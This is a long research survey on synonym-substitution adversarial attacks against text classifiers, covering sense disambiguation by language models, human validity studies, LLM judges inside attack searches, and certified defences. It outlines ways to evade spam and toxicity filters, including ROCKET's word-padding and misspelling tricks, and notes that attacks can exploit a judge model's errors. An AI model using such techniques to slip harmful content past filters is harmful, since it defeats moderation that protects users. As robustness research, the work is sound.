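For decades, programs struggled to beat the simple rule of always choosing the first sense WordNet lists, but they no longer do. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 language models on 4,861 words in context, each with more than one sense. The table gives some of their results and those of older systems trained specifically for this task. For the last column, the researchers merged WordNet senses that express much the same concept.

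| System | Right WordNet sense | Right broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first-listed sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |
| BEM (2020) | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| SANDWiCH (2025) | 85.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Opus 4.8 for 6% of items) | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |

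The differences among the top three are too small to be statistically reliable.

Part of the improvement comes from better answer keys. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 85.4% against the benchmark's original labels, 91.8% against a version corrected in 2022 and 95.6% against the new version. For the new version, three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 items, chosen because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants gave answers that differed from the existing label. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. Choosing items this way may favour language models, but it doesn't seem to favour GPT-5.5 alone. The new labels raised its score by 3.8 points and that of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were chosen, by 3.3. Even with the 2022 labels, all three leading models score about 92%, compared with 86.1% for the best older system.

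The remaining errors are partly due to WordNet's fine sense distinctions. All three lexicographers agreed on a sense for only 124 of the 363 disputed items. One dispute was over whether "the past week" means any seven days or seven days starting on a Sunday. The synonyms for such neighbouring senses may well be interchangeable, so the broad-sense score is in some ways a better guide to how well an attack would work.

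Philippov and colleagues warn that their test is easier than identifying a meaning unaided, because the models choose from a list of WordNet senses. This hardly matters for a WordNet attack, which has the same list. The models also don't depend on the most common sense being listed first. When the researchers shuffled the senses, the accuracy of always picking the first one fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, while five leading model configurations lost an average of 0.23 points.

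Rare senses are still a weak point, at least for smaller and older models. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) gives the example of a "final shot" that engineers delayed because of an ignition problem. Here "shot" means a rocket launch, but a model may read it as gunfire. When the researchers trained small models on general collections of sense-tagged text, the models improved on ordinary test sets but did worse than before on two sets of difficult and rare cases. BALANCER tries to correct this bias towards common senses by finding the same number of example sentences for every plausible sense before a model chooses. The same bias could affect an attack, for example by leading a program to read the "bright spots" of a film as spots of light.

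Cost is no longer a good reason to skip disambiguation. An attack on 1,000 news stories of 40 words each would need at most 40,000 sense decisions. At the prices Philippov and colleagues report, these would cost about $430 with GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, or $1.40 with Gemma 4 31B. Gemma is an open model and still gets 92.4% right.

### Several swaps in one text

An attack usually replaces several words, and a single wrong sense can spoil the text. If a program picks the right sense with probability *p* and its errors are independent, all *k* replacements have the right sense with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 7, this is 21%. PWWS replaced an average of 6.4 words per news story in the sample Chiang and Lee examined, and about a dozen per review in the IMDB reviews Ren and colleagues attacked.

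| Accuracy per word | 3 swaps | 7 swaps | 12 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.6% (first-listed sense) | 23% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| 85.2% (SANDWiCH) | 62% | 33% | 15% |
| 95.6% (GPT-5.5) | 87% | 73% | 58% |
| 98.7% (GPT-5.5, broad senses) | 96% | 91% | 85% |

With the older systems, most news stories with seven swaps would still contain a wrong sense. With GPT-5.5, about three quarters would not.

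If errors cluster in a few difficult texts, more of the other texts will be free of them than the table indicates. But the search may be more likely to select synonyms from senses the program chose wrongly, because they disturb the classifier more. Suppose such synonyms are twice as likely to be used. An accuracy of 95.6% over all words then becomes 0.956 / (0.956 + 2 × 0.044), or 91.6%, among the words the attack replaces, and the chance that all seven senses are correct falls from 73% to 54%.

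### The right sense and still the wrong word

If a word's senses are clearly distinct, a good replacement has to match the right one, but matching the sense isn't enough. "Recommend" and "commend" share a synset, yet changing "this film comes highly recommended" to "this film comes highly commended" can turn strong praise into an honourable mention. "Highly recommend" is a collocation, a pairing of words that speakers habitually use together, whereas judges often use "highly commended" for an entry that just missed a prize.

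Synonyms can also differ in strength. WordNet puts "love" and "enjoy" in one synset for getting pleasure from something, but "I enjoyed the film" is weaker than "I loved the film". "Cheap" and "inexpensive" also share a synset, but "cheap" is less flattering in a hotel review. In a sentiment test, such differences can matter more than a wrong sense, since a classifier should become less confident when "loved" changes to "enjoyed". A substitution can also change the register, as when "taradiddle" replaces "story".

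WordNet doesn't record any of this reliably, so even a perfect disambiguator would let these swaps through. The disambiguator would also exclude good replacements that WordNet doesn't list. For example, changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly rate it" is natural in British English and keeps the reviewer's opinion, but "rate" isn't in any of WordNet's three synsets for "recommend".

Researchers call this broader problem lexical substitution. People read a sentence with one word marked and write down words that could replace it without changing the meaning much. Researchers then judge programs against these answers. The task doesn't require anyone to name a sense. A person who suggests "rate" for "recommend" has understood the word correctly and noticed that the replacement has to follow "highly". For an attack, these answers would be better candidates than the words in a synset, but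 people would have to write new ones for every sentence, which a language model can do automatically.

### Asking a language model for synonyms

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents LLM-Attack, which is built around this idea. The attack ranks words by the same saliency measure as PWWS. For each important word, it gives the language model ChatGLM-Pro the whole sentence and asks for 15 synonyms that would preserve its meaning and grammar, with the closest first. The model never chooses from a list of senses, but it can use the context to infer the intended meaning.

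The attack changes at most 40% of the words, leaves names and pronouns alone, and checks part of speech, word embeddings and sentence similarity. Wang and colleagues knew that the sentence encoder was poor at detecting wrong senses and used it mainly to catch unusable output, such as extra text around the list of synonyms.

They attacked BERT with 500 texts from each of three review datasets. They also ran TextFooler and BAE with their original settings and again with LLM-Attack's constraints.

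| Attack | Film review sentences | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, same constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, same constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under the same constraints, LLM-Attack succeeded more often than BAE and less often than TextFooler. Two people then labelled texts altered by the three constrained attacks. They correctly labelled 89.1% of the LLM-Attack texts, 78.3% of the TextFooler texts and 77.2% of the BAE texts, compared with 90.2% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of the LLM-Attack texts, 56.5% of the TextFooler texts and 39.1% of the BAE texts.

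The sample seems to have been small. All of these percentages are consistent with 92 judgements per attack, or 46 texts with two judges each. If that was the sample size, the advantage over TextFooler in correct labels is only ten judgements. The difference in suspicion is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The paper's showcase example is less impressive than the ratings. A review says that patient viewers will "be rewarded with some fine acting", and LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged". The replacement has roughly the right sense, but few English speakers would say that someone is "advantaged with" good acting. Both judges understandably preferred it to the alternatives, which were TextFooler's "be recompense with some wondrous acting" and BAE's change of "fine acting" to "bad acting".

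LLM-Attack comes closer to sense-first substitution than any WordNet attack, but it doesn't test how much choosing the right sense helps. The experiment doesn't include a version that uses WordNet synonyms under the same constraints, and ChatGLM-Pro's candidates may differ from those of the other attacks in grammar, register and many other ways.

### Language models as judges of meaning

A language model can also compare the finished text with the original. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, asked people and GPT-4 to rate how well altered texts kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then recalculated each attack's success rate without the texts whose meaning had changed too much.

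| Attack | Success rate | After human ratings | After GPT-4 ratings | Share of successes people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 18% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 12% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% | 31% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% | 56% |

People rejected two thirds of the texts with which PWWS had fooled the classifier, but they rejected an even larger share of TextFooler's, even though only TextFooler has a constraint on meaning. The source of the candidate words may explain the difference. PWWS uses WordNet synonyms, which match at least one sense of the original word. TextFooler uses neighbors in an embedding space, and when Chiang and Lee drew 30 candidates per word from that space, an average of about 27 were neither synonyms nor forms of the original word.

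The human ratings also suggest that readers tolerate some wrong senses. If a third of PWWS's synonyms have the right sense, a text with three swaps would have all three right only about 4% of the time, but people accepted 33% of the texts. Either many texts had only one or two swaps, or readers found some wrong-sense synonyms close enough.

The five human raters were authors on the paper. They worked independently and followed the same instructions as GPT-4, but they presumably knew what result the team hoped for. Ratings from outsiders would be more convincing.

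GPT-4 gave the same score as people 72% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. The 99% figure is weak evidence of agreement when most scores are low, because a judge who gave every text a 2 would be within one point of every score from 1 to 3. One point can also decide whether a text counts as valid. The success rates in the table are stronger evidence. GPT-4 and the people differ by only 0.1 percentage points for PWWS, though by 6.5 for the genetic attack.

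### A small judge inside the search

Calling GPT-4 for every possible swap would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to judge them. They attacked BERT with PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack on 15,300 texts from five datasets and collected 13,797 altered texts that it misclassified. GPT-4 scored each one and explained its score. They used about 12,000 of these examples to train TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. The resulting model, AVLLM, writes a short comparison of the original and altered texts and then gives a score.

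AVLLM matched the human scores exactly 86% of the time but matched GPT-4's only 66% of the time, which is odd because it was trained on GPT-4's scores. Training could have smoothed out random variation in GPT-4's scoring, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

The researchers used AVLLM in two ways. In one experiment, they ran the attacks as usual and afterwards discarded texts that scored below 3. In another, they built AVLLM into the search, which then had to find swaps that AVLLM approved before trying them on the classifier. These are the success rates for PWWS against BERT:

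| Dataset | No judge, first and second experiment | Judge applied afterwards | Judge inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 66.0%, 74.7% | 7.2% | 36.8% |
| IMDB reviews | 94.5%, 94.5% | 20.6% | 47.9% |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 79.8%, 78.0% | 18.4% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | 81.7%, 77.4% | 16.7% | 45.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.5%, 85.6% | 13.6% | 47.0% |

An ordinary search stops at the first text that fools the classifier, even if a better one exists. When AVLLM is part of the search, the search rejects bad swaps and keeps looking, so it succeeds two to five times as often as when AVLLM only filters the results. This produces more usable test examples. The difference also suggests that discarding bad texts afterwards makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

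### Does the judge become a target?

The higher success rates may also include texts that AVLLM wrongly accepts. An attack that searches for swaps the judge will accept can find the judge's mistakes as well as good synonyms, much as an attack can exploit a sentence encoder. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad swaps and its mistakes are independent. If the search tries 20 bad swaps, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A judge with excellent accuracy on a fixed set of texts can therefore be too inaccurate to serve as a filter that the attack queries repeatedly.

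Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they had GPT-4 check texts from attacks with AVLLM built in. The results are averages over PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and A2T:

| Constraint | MR, before and after GPT-4's check | SST-2, before and after GPT-4's check |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's usual constraints | 86.2%, 25.6% | 85.8%, 19.2% |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.90 | 25.6%, 12.9% | 25.8%, 12.1% |
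| AVLLM score of at least 2 | 74.1%, 27.1% | 76.3%, 26.1% |
| AVLLM score of at least 3 | 52.3%, 37.8% | 61.8%, 42.5% |
| AVLLM score of at least 4 | 24.5%, 19.8% | 41.4%, 33.2% |

A minimum score of 3 worked best and yielded about three times as many successful texts accepted by GPT-4 as the sentence-similarity check. But GPT-4 still rejected 28% of the texts the judge approved on MR and 31% on SST-2, and about a fifth when the minimum score was 4. The judge also slowed the attack. With a minimum score of 3, the average time to find a successful text on MR rose from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds.

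It isn't clear how many of the rejected texts exploited mistakes specific to AVLLM, because two judges can disagree even about texts that no search has selected. Comparing rejection rates at the same AVLLM score for texts found with and without AVLLM in the search would help separate the two causes. GPT-4 is also a lenient choice of second judge, because AVLLM was trained on GPT-4's scores and may make the same mistakes. The paper reports no human ratings for texts from attacks that included AVLLM.

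Some of the printed examples suggest that people would reject more of them. A reviewer on a restaurant site wrote of a show that "it really wasn't worth seeing". With AVLLM in the search, BAE changed this to "it almost wasn't needed seeing", which is ungrammatical and no longer clearly negative. PWWS, also with AVLLM, changed "the lower depths" to "the small depths". The paper presents both as improvements on what the attacks produced without AVLLM, and the first is arguably closer to the original meaning than BAE's earlier "sometimes wasn't worth seeing".

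The scoring instructions may be partly responsible, because they tell the judge to expect minor grammatical errors and to score only meaning. In the paper's scored examples, "a solid labor" gets 4 out of 5 as a replacement for "a solid job", and "unfeigned star" gets 5 as a replacement for "true star". Both replacements have an appropriate sense, but neither phrase sounds natural. A judge with these instructions can catch many wrong senses and still miss the problems of collocation and register that make "commend" a poor substitute for "recommend". Separately asking the judge whether a person would write the sentence could help, as long as someone who played no part in the search checks the final texts.

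## When an altered text counts as a successful attack

In papers on synonym attacks, an altered text must usually meet three conditions: it keeps its meaning, it keeps its true label, and a reader notices nothing strange. Jin and colleagues, for example, claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the classes people assign. But a replacement can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. Much of the disagreement about how vulnerable classifiers are arises because studies differ in which of these conditions they tested.

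### Three separate conditions

Suppose an attack turns a text *x* into *x′*. The meaning condition requires *x′* to mean the same as *x*. The label condition requires only that the correct label stay the same. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes the label condition as leaving the "should-be" output unchanged, and notes that few of the attacks it reviews took it into account. The third condition is that a reader who sees only *x′* should not suspect that a program altered it.

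Many papers call the third condition "imperceptibility", a word borrowed from work on images. Hidden characters can change a text invisibly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), which tests spam filters for text messages, includes an attack with imperceptible changes and checks that they survive delivery to a phone. A synonym, however, is always visible. Morris separates visual from semantic imperceptibility, but the semantic kind is the same as the meaning condition.

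These three swaps each fail exactly one condition:

| Swap | Source | Same meaning | Same label | Goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fell on his backside" to "fell on his ass", for a profanity filter | WordNet | yes | no | yes |
| "made up a story" to "made up a taradiddle", in a film review | WordNet | yes | yes | no |
| "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the deepest movies", in a scathing review | HowNet | no | yes | yes |

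The third swap, from an experiment by Mozes and colleagues, changed a classifier's answer from negative to positive. Readers gave the altered review the lowest sentiment score, 1 out of 5, so the negative label was still correct. They rated its naturalness 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the original, even though "deepest" is not a synonym for "dullest".

### Judging one replacement at a time

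*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) is the harshest assessment of whether attacks meet the meaning condition. The researchers attacked BERT classifiers for AG's News stories and short Yelp reviews with PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE. Mechanical Turk workers rated individual word replacements, not whole texts. For each attack, they saw 100 word pairs without context and another 100 replacements in an 11-word stretch of text. They rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

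| Attack | Average rating, word alone and in context | Rated above 5, word alone and in context |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88, 3.47 | 22%, 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83, 2.70 | 21%, 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27, 2.55 | 4%, 7% |
| BAE | 1.64, 1.85 | 0%, 3% |

PWWS is the only attack whose average fell by more than half a point when workers saw the context. Wrong-sense synonyms should produce this pattern, since "lineage" is a fair synonym for "blood" until the reader sees that the sentence is about a blood test. Hauser and colleagues also conclude that WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word in a way that doesn't fit the sentence. This result supports Chiang and Lee's finding without relying on their error-prone disambiguator. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sets of 100 replacements were different, and chance could explain the drop from 21% to 13%.

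Workers can also misunderstand the question. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanation and test pairs, and rejected workers who gave strange answers.

To get from replacements to whole texts, they call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. Let *q* be the share of acceptable replacements and *p(i)* the share of successful texts with *i* replacements. Then:

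P(valid) ≈ *p*(1)*q* + *p*(2)*q*² + *p*(3)*q*³ + …

With PWWS's *q* of 0.13, a text with one replacement has a 13% chance of being valid, a text with two has 1.7%, and a text with three has 0.2%. Almost all the texts that this formula counts as valid therefore have only one or two changes. The estimated share of valid texts is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The paper's headline result, that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning, comes from these estimates.

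The formula assumes that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but think the estimate is generous, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The estimate could also be too low, because if good replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts will have only good ones. For example, if *q* is 0.40 in a quarter of the texts and 0.04 in the rest, the average is still 0.13, but the share of valid texts among those with three replacements rises from 0.2% to 1.6%.

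The ratings of single replacements are therefore more reliable than the headline figure. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, raters compared whole texts and accepted a third of the PWWS examples, far more than the formula predicts. But both studies found that most of the successful PWWS texts had changed in meaning.

### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey covering all three conditions in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used nine attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and Yelp reviews, and 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, and judged the sentiment of each and whether a computer had altered it. Later, they compared four altered texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived on a scale from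 1 to 4.

| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| HowNet attack | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

In this table too, an attack can do well on one condition and poorly on another. BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, but readers labelled them barely better than chance. A language model chose its replacements, so they tend to read naturally even when they reverse the opinion. TextFooler's texts raised more suspicion but nearly always kept their label.

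Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would assign 28% of the altered texts to a different class from the original. This figure overstates the effect of the attacks, because readers also misclassified 11% of the unaltered texts. If readers make mistakes at that rate whether or not a text was altered, about 78% of the altered texts kept their true label, as did about 82% of those from PWWS.

When people thought a text had been altered, they picked out 45% of the replaced words. They found 52% when told how many words to look for. PWWS scored lowest of the nine attacks for clarity, at 2.26 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the original texts.

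The researchers sampled texts evenly across bands, from under 5% of the words changed to 40%, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the study than in an attack's normal output. This probably inflates the figures for suspicion, which rose with the number of changes. The sampling also favours the genetic attack, which could change at most 20% of the words. It shouldn't much affect the figures for labels, since the researchers found no link between labels and the number of changes.

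They also conclude that bad grammar doesn't make readers more suspicious, but they may have misread their results. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects the rules of grammar. If "yes" and "no" in their table answer that question, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and only 44.6% of those they found grammatical.

How suspicious people are of altered texts depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale, from "very confident" that a person wrote the text unaided to "very confident" that a computer altered it. They tested film review sentences altered by TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and an attack that introduces typing errors. People gave one of the two suspicious scores to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the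 originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39 percentage points, compared with ten here.

Tonni and colleagues note that if every score except the most trusting counts as suspicion, the figure for altered texts rises to 71%, closer to the earlier study's 60%. The figure for originals also rises, to 61%, so the gap is still only ten points. Their sample did not include PWWS or the HowNet attack, which had the highest suspicion rates in the earlier study. Readers suspect altered texts more often than originals, but neither study gives a general rate.

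### People as attackers

Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could choose better synonyms than programs. They asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa film review classifier by replacing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's output after every change, and highlighting showed which words influenced it most. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results, along with versions of the same 170 reviews from four attack programs.

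| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| HowNet attack | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people found a sentiment-preserving example for about 28% of the reviews, while the HowNet attack found one for about 82%. The human texts were not more natural than the programs' texts to a statistically significant degree. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often than the crowd workers.

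The low figure for sentiment is odd, since the workers had instructions to preserve the meaning. They may have targeted the words that carry the opinion. In the review with the "dullest" film, the worker changed that word to "simplest". A program that can make thousands of queries can find an unimportant word whose replacement changes the classifier's prediction, but a person with a dozen tries has to choose the obvious words.

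The study suggests that valid attacks by word replacement are possible but hard to write. The workers couldn't add or remove words or rephrase a sentence, so the study doesn't set an upper limit on what people can do. Someone free to rewrite "one of the dullest movies I've ever seen" as "I nearly fell asleep" has many more options.

### Why the attackers' own tests look better

The human tests in papers that introduce attacks usually give much better results. Several of them cover PWWS or its candidates, and the answer depends on what the readers had to judge:

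| What readers judged | Study | Result for PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| The label of a long film review | Ren and colleagues | 88–93% correct |
| The label of a text of up to 50 words | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 74.8% correct |
| The meaning of a whole text | Zhou and colleagues | 33% acceptable |
| The meaning of one replacement in context | Hauser and colleagues | 13% acceptable |

These results are compatible. Readers can still tell the verdict of a long review after an attack ruins a few words, but a shorter text leaves them fewer intact words to judge from. This probably explains most of the difference between the first two rows, and why Zang and colleagues found that only about 70% of altered single sentences kept their sentiment. The last two rows show whether the meaning was preserved, which is a stricter requirement in a sentiment task.

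Hauser and colleagues add that the form's layout affects workers' judgements. Workers who see two long documents that differ by a few words are likely to call them similar without reading closely. The form Hauser and colleagues used highlighted the changed word, which may instead lead workers to object to a small difference that an ordinary reader would overlook.

### Does an invalid example still reveal a fault?

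Hauser and colleagues argue that success rates that rely on bad replacements greatly overstate how weak classifiers are. When they required each new word to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one, PWWS's success rate fell from 65% to 16% on AG's News and from 92% to 33% on Yelp. TextFooler already had that check on words, but its separate check on sentence similarity compared each altered text with the previous version. When they compared it with the original text instead, using the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News. They would rather see an attack succeed on 10% to 20% of texts with valid examples than on 80% to 90% with nonsense.

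A classifier is arguably wrong whenever it gives the wrong label, however the text was produced. If about 82% of PWWS's texts kept their true label, most of its successes are real errors. Hauser and colleagues define an adversarial example as a text that is similar enough to the original but gets a different answer, whatever the altered text's true label. The "deepest" review fails the stricter standard of unchanged meaning, but the classifier still called a scathing review positive. The similarity filter also removes some good synonyms, so the fall in PWWS's success rate doesn't prove that all the lost examples were bad.

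In the classifier's defense, its mistakes may reflect how it handles rare words, or words it associates with another topic, rather than how it handles synonyms. Hauser and colleagues found that the words PWWS replaced in AG's News had a median of 889 occurrences in the classifier's training data, while the words it put in had a median of 24. On Yelp, the medians were 5,715 and 13. The new words were also less typical of the correct class: on AG's News, 60% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in the true class, compared with 16% of their replacements. A search that tries hundreds of strange sentences will also find some that almost any classifier gets wrong, which is weak evidence of its error rate on text that people write.

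A good classifier should cope with one rare word when the rest of the review is clear, just as a reader who has never met "taradiddle" can still tell praise from criticism. Altered texts that fool the classifier while keeping their correct label therefore expose faults, and it is reasonable to count them when testing whether a classifier can be fooled. They can't show that the classifier fails on synonyms unless someone has checked that the replacements are synonyms. The success rates in most papers don't measure either kind of failure exactly, because they also include texts whose correct label has changed.

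### What a spammer needs

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object to the third condition. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter wants to fool the filter and get the abuse across, and doesn't care if the message looks odd. Chen and colleagues therefore rank success rate, preserved harmful content and few queries above small changes and good style.

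They also point out that real attackers rarely see a filter's probabilities and learn only whether a message got through. So Chen and colleagues attacked BERT under that restriction, on datasets for tasks where someone might want to deceive a classifier. For comparison, they wrote ROCKET, an attack based on tricks they had seen real users try. It adds harmless words such as "peace" to the beginning or end of a message, then inserts spaces or symbols into words, or deletes, swaps or changes letters.

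| Dataset | PWWS | HowNet attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, spam | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Enron, spam | 0.0% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| HSOL, hate speech | 9.9% | 66.9% | 72.4% |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | 20.2% | 51.9% | 64.2% |
| EDENCE, sensitive information | 46.0% | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| FAS, sensitive information | 36.5% | 61.4% | 82.0% |

PWWS almost never got spam past this filter, although papers often cite spammers as a reason to study synonym attacks. On SpamAssassin it also averaged 1,309 queries, compared with 60 for ROCKET. PWWS failed partly because of the restriction, since it uses probabilities to rank words. But ROCKET, which doesn't need probabilities, hardly did better on spam. The filters were over 99% accurate, and a spam email may contain too many clues for a few changes to hide.

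People also scored how well the altered texts kept their harmful content, from 0 to 2. On toxic messages, PWWS scored 0.94, the HowNet attack 0.69 and ROCKET 1.98. In one example, PWWS changed the "toaster" in a vulgar joke to a "wassailer". WordNet lists both words for a person who proposes a toast, so this is another wrong sense, and it removes both the joke and the offence. It's true that a spammer doesn't need perfect synonyms, but this is only a weak defence of WordNet attacks, because a spammer who doesn't care about style can misspell a word and keep its meaning.

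The best reply to Chen and colleagues is that some attackers need their text to look natural. Tonni and colleagues cite fake reviews, which should look as if a customer wrote them, and phishing emails, whose readers may have learned to watch for strange wording. Spelling and grammar checkers can also catch misspellings easily, as the 2019 survey notes. Chen and colleagues partly agree, writing that spam and fake news work better when they look natural. They rank appearance second, but only when an attacker has to choose.

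Researchers haven't settled on one standard since. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* requires that an altered message keep its meaning and that the user not notice the change. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), which tests language models as spam detectors, lets the attacker replace only spam keywords, using synonyms from a thesaurus, and leaves web addresses, phone numbers and email addresses unchanged. This rule makes sense for spam because a message with a broken link is useless to the sender even if every word keeps its sense. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses the datasets that Chen and colleagues collected, but measures the quality of its texts by sentence similarity, fluency and grammar, which are poor measures of whether a text still makes its threat or sales pitch.

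### Promises about every listed synonym

The sense problem affects defences as well, because many of them use a synonym list to decide which changes a classifier should withstand. The strongest kind of defence is certified robustness. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, define it as follows. Each word *x* has a set *S*ₓ that contains the word and its listed synonyms. For a text *X* with true label *y*, let *S*(*X*) be every text that an attacker can make by choosing one member of the set for each word. A classifier *f* is certified robust on *X* if:

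f(X′) = f(X) = y for every X′ in S(X)

Nobody can check all these texts one by one, so SAFER uses a vote. It makes random copies of the text, replacing each word with one of up to 100 related words, then has the classifier label every copy and picks the most common label. A word and its synonym have many related words in common, so if an attacker swaps one for the other, the copies will be similar to those of the original text and the vote can't change much.

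For each word, let *q*ₓ be the share of related words it has in common with whichever listed synonym overlaps least. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the vote can change by more than:

*Q* = 1 − (the product of *q*ₓ over all the words)

The certificate holds if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2*Q*. For example, if two words have overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90 and all the others have 1, *Q* is 1 − 0.855, or 0.145. A lead of 80% to 20% is then enough, because the difference of 0.60 is more than 2*Q*, which is 0.29. SAFER estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small, controlled chance of being wrong.

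SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT as the classifier and 81.16% with a CNN, slightly more than the best earlier method's 79.74%. With a CNN, it certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews.

The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it covers only the words on SAFER's synonym list. The list comes from word embeddings rather than WordNet, and it pairs words whose cosine similarity is at least 0.8 in a space much like the one TextFooler uses. Each word has the same synonyms in every sentence, so the list can include words for the wrong sense. SAFER then follows chains of synonyms to find related words for its random copies, so if the list paired "bright" with both "smart" and "sunny", SAFER would treat "smart" and "sunny" as related.

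If a synonym list includes the wrong senses, a guarantee that substitutions from it won't change a classifier's label can be too strict for some words and fail to cover others. If the list followed WordNet, a classifier would have to give the same label to a review that praises a director's "tremendous skill" and one that mocks his "terrible skill", so a classifier that correctly tells them apart would fail. The guarantee wouldn't cover changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly rate it", because WordNet doesn't list "rate" as a synonym for "recommend". Ye and colleagues mention attacks with words outside the list as a problem for future work.

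The length of the synonym list also affects certified accuracy. Adding a word to *S*ₓ gives the attacker more texts to choose from, so it can never make a given classifier easier to certify. With no synonyms, every correctly labelled text would pass. Certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the list, and a higher figure on a shorter list may not be an improvement.

*S-GBT*, from 2026, takes a different route. It limits how fast a classifier's output can change as the word embeddings change. If *δ* is the difference between the embeddings of the original and altered texts, the change in an output *F* is at most:

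Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Here *M* contains upper limits on the slope of the output, and *T* contains upper limits on its curvature. Penalizing both during training makes the output smoother. The guarantee depends on the distance between two words' embeddings, so it is strong for close words and weak for distant ones, whether or not the two words are synonyms in the sentence.

The experiments test the classifiers against PWWS, the HowNet attack and others. Many of the replacements will be outside S-GBT's own synonym list, which has at most eight embedding neighbours for each word, so the results are evidence about these particular attacks, not about S-GBT's guarantee. The paper calls its 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers certified accuracy, but the results table reports accuracy under attack.

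These are the results for a two-directional LSTM. GBM is an earlier defence that limits only the slope.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy under HowNet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, standard | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, S-GBT | 88.4% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, standard | 74.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
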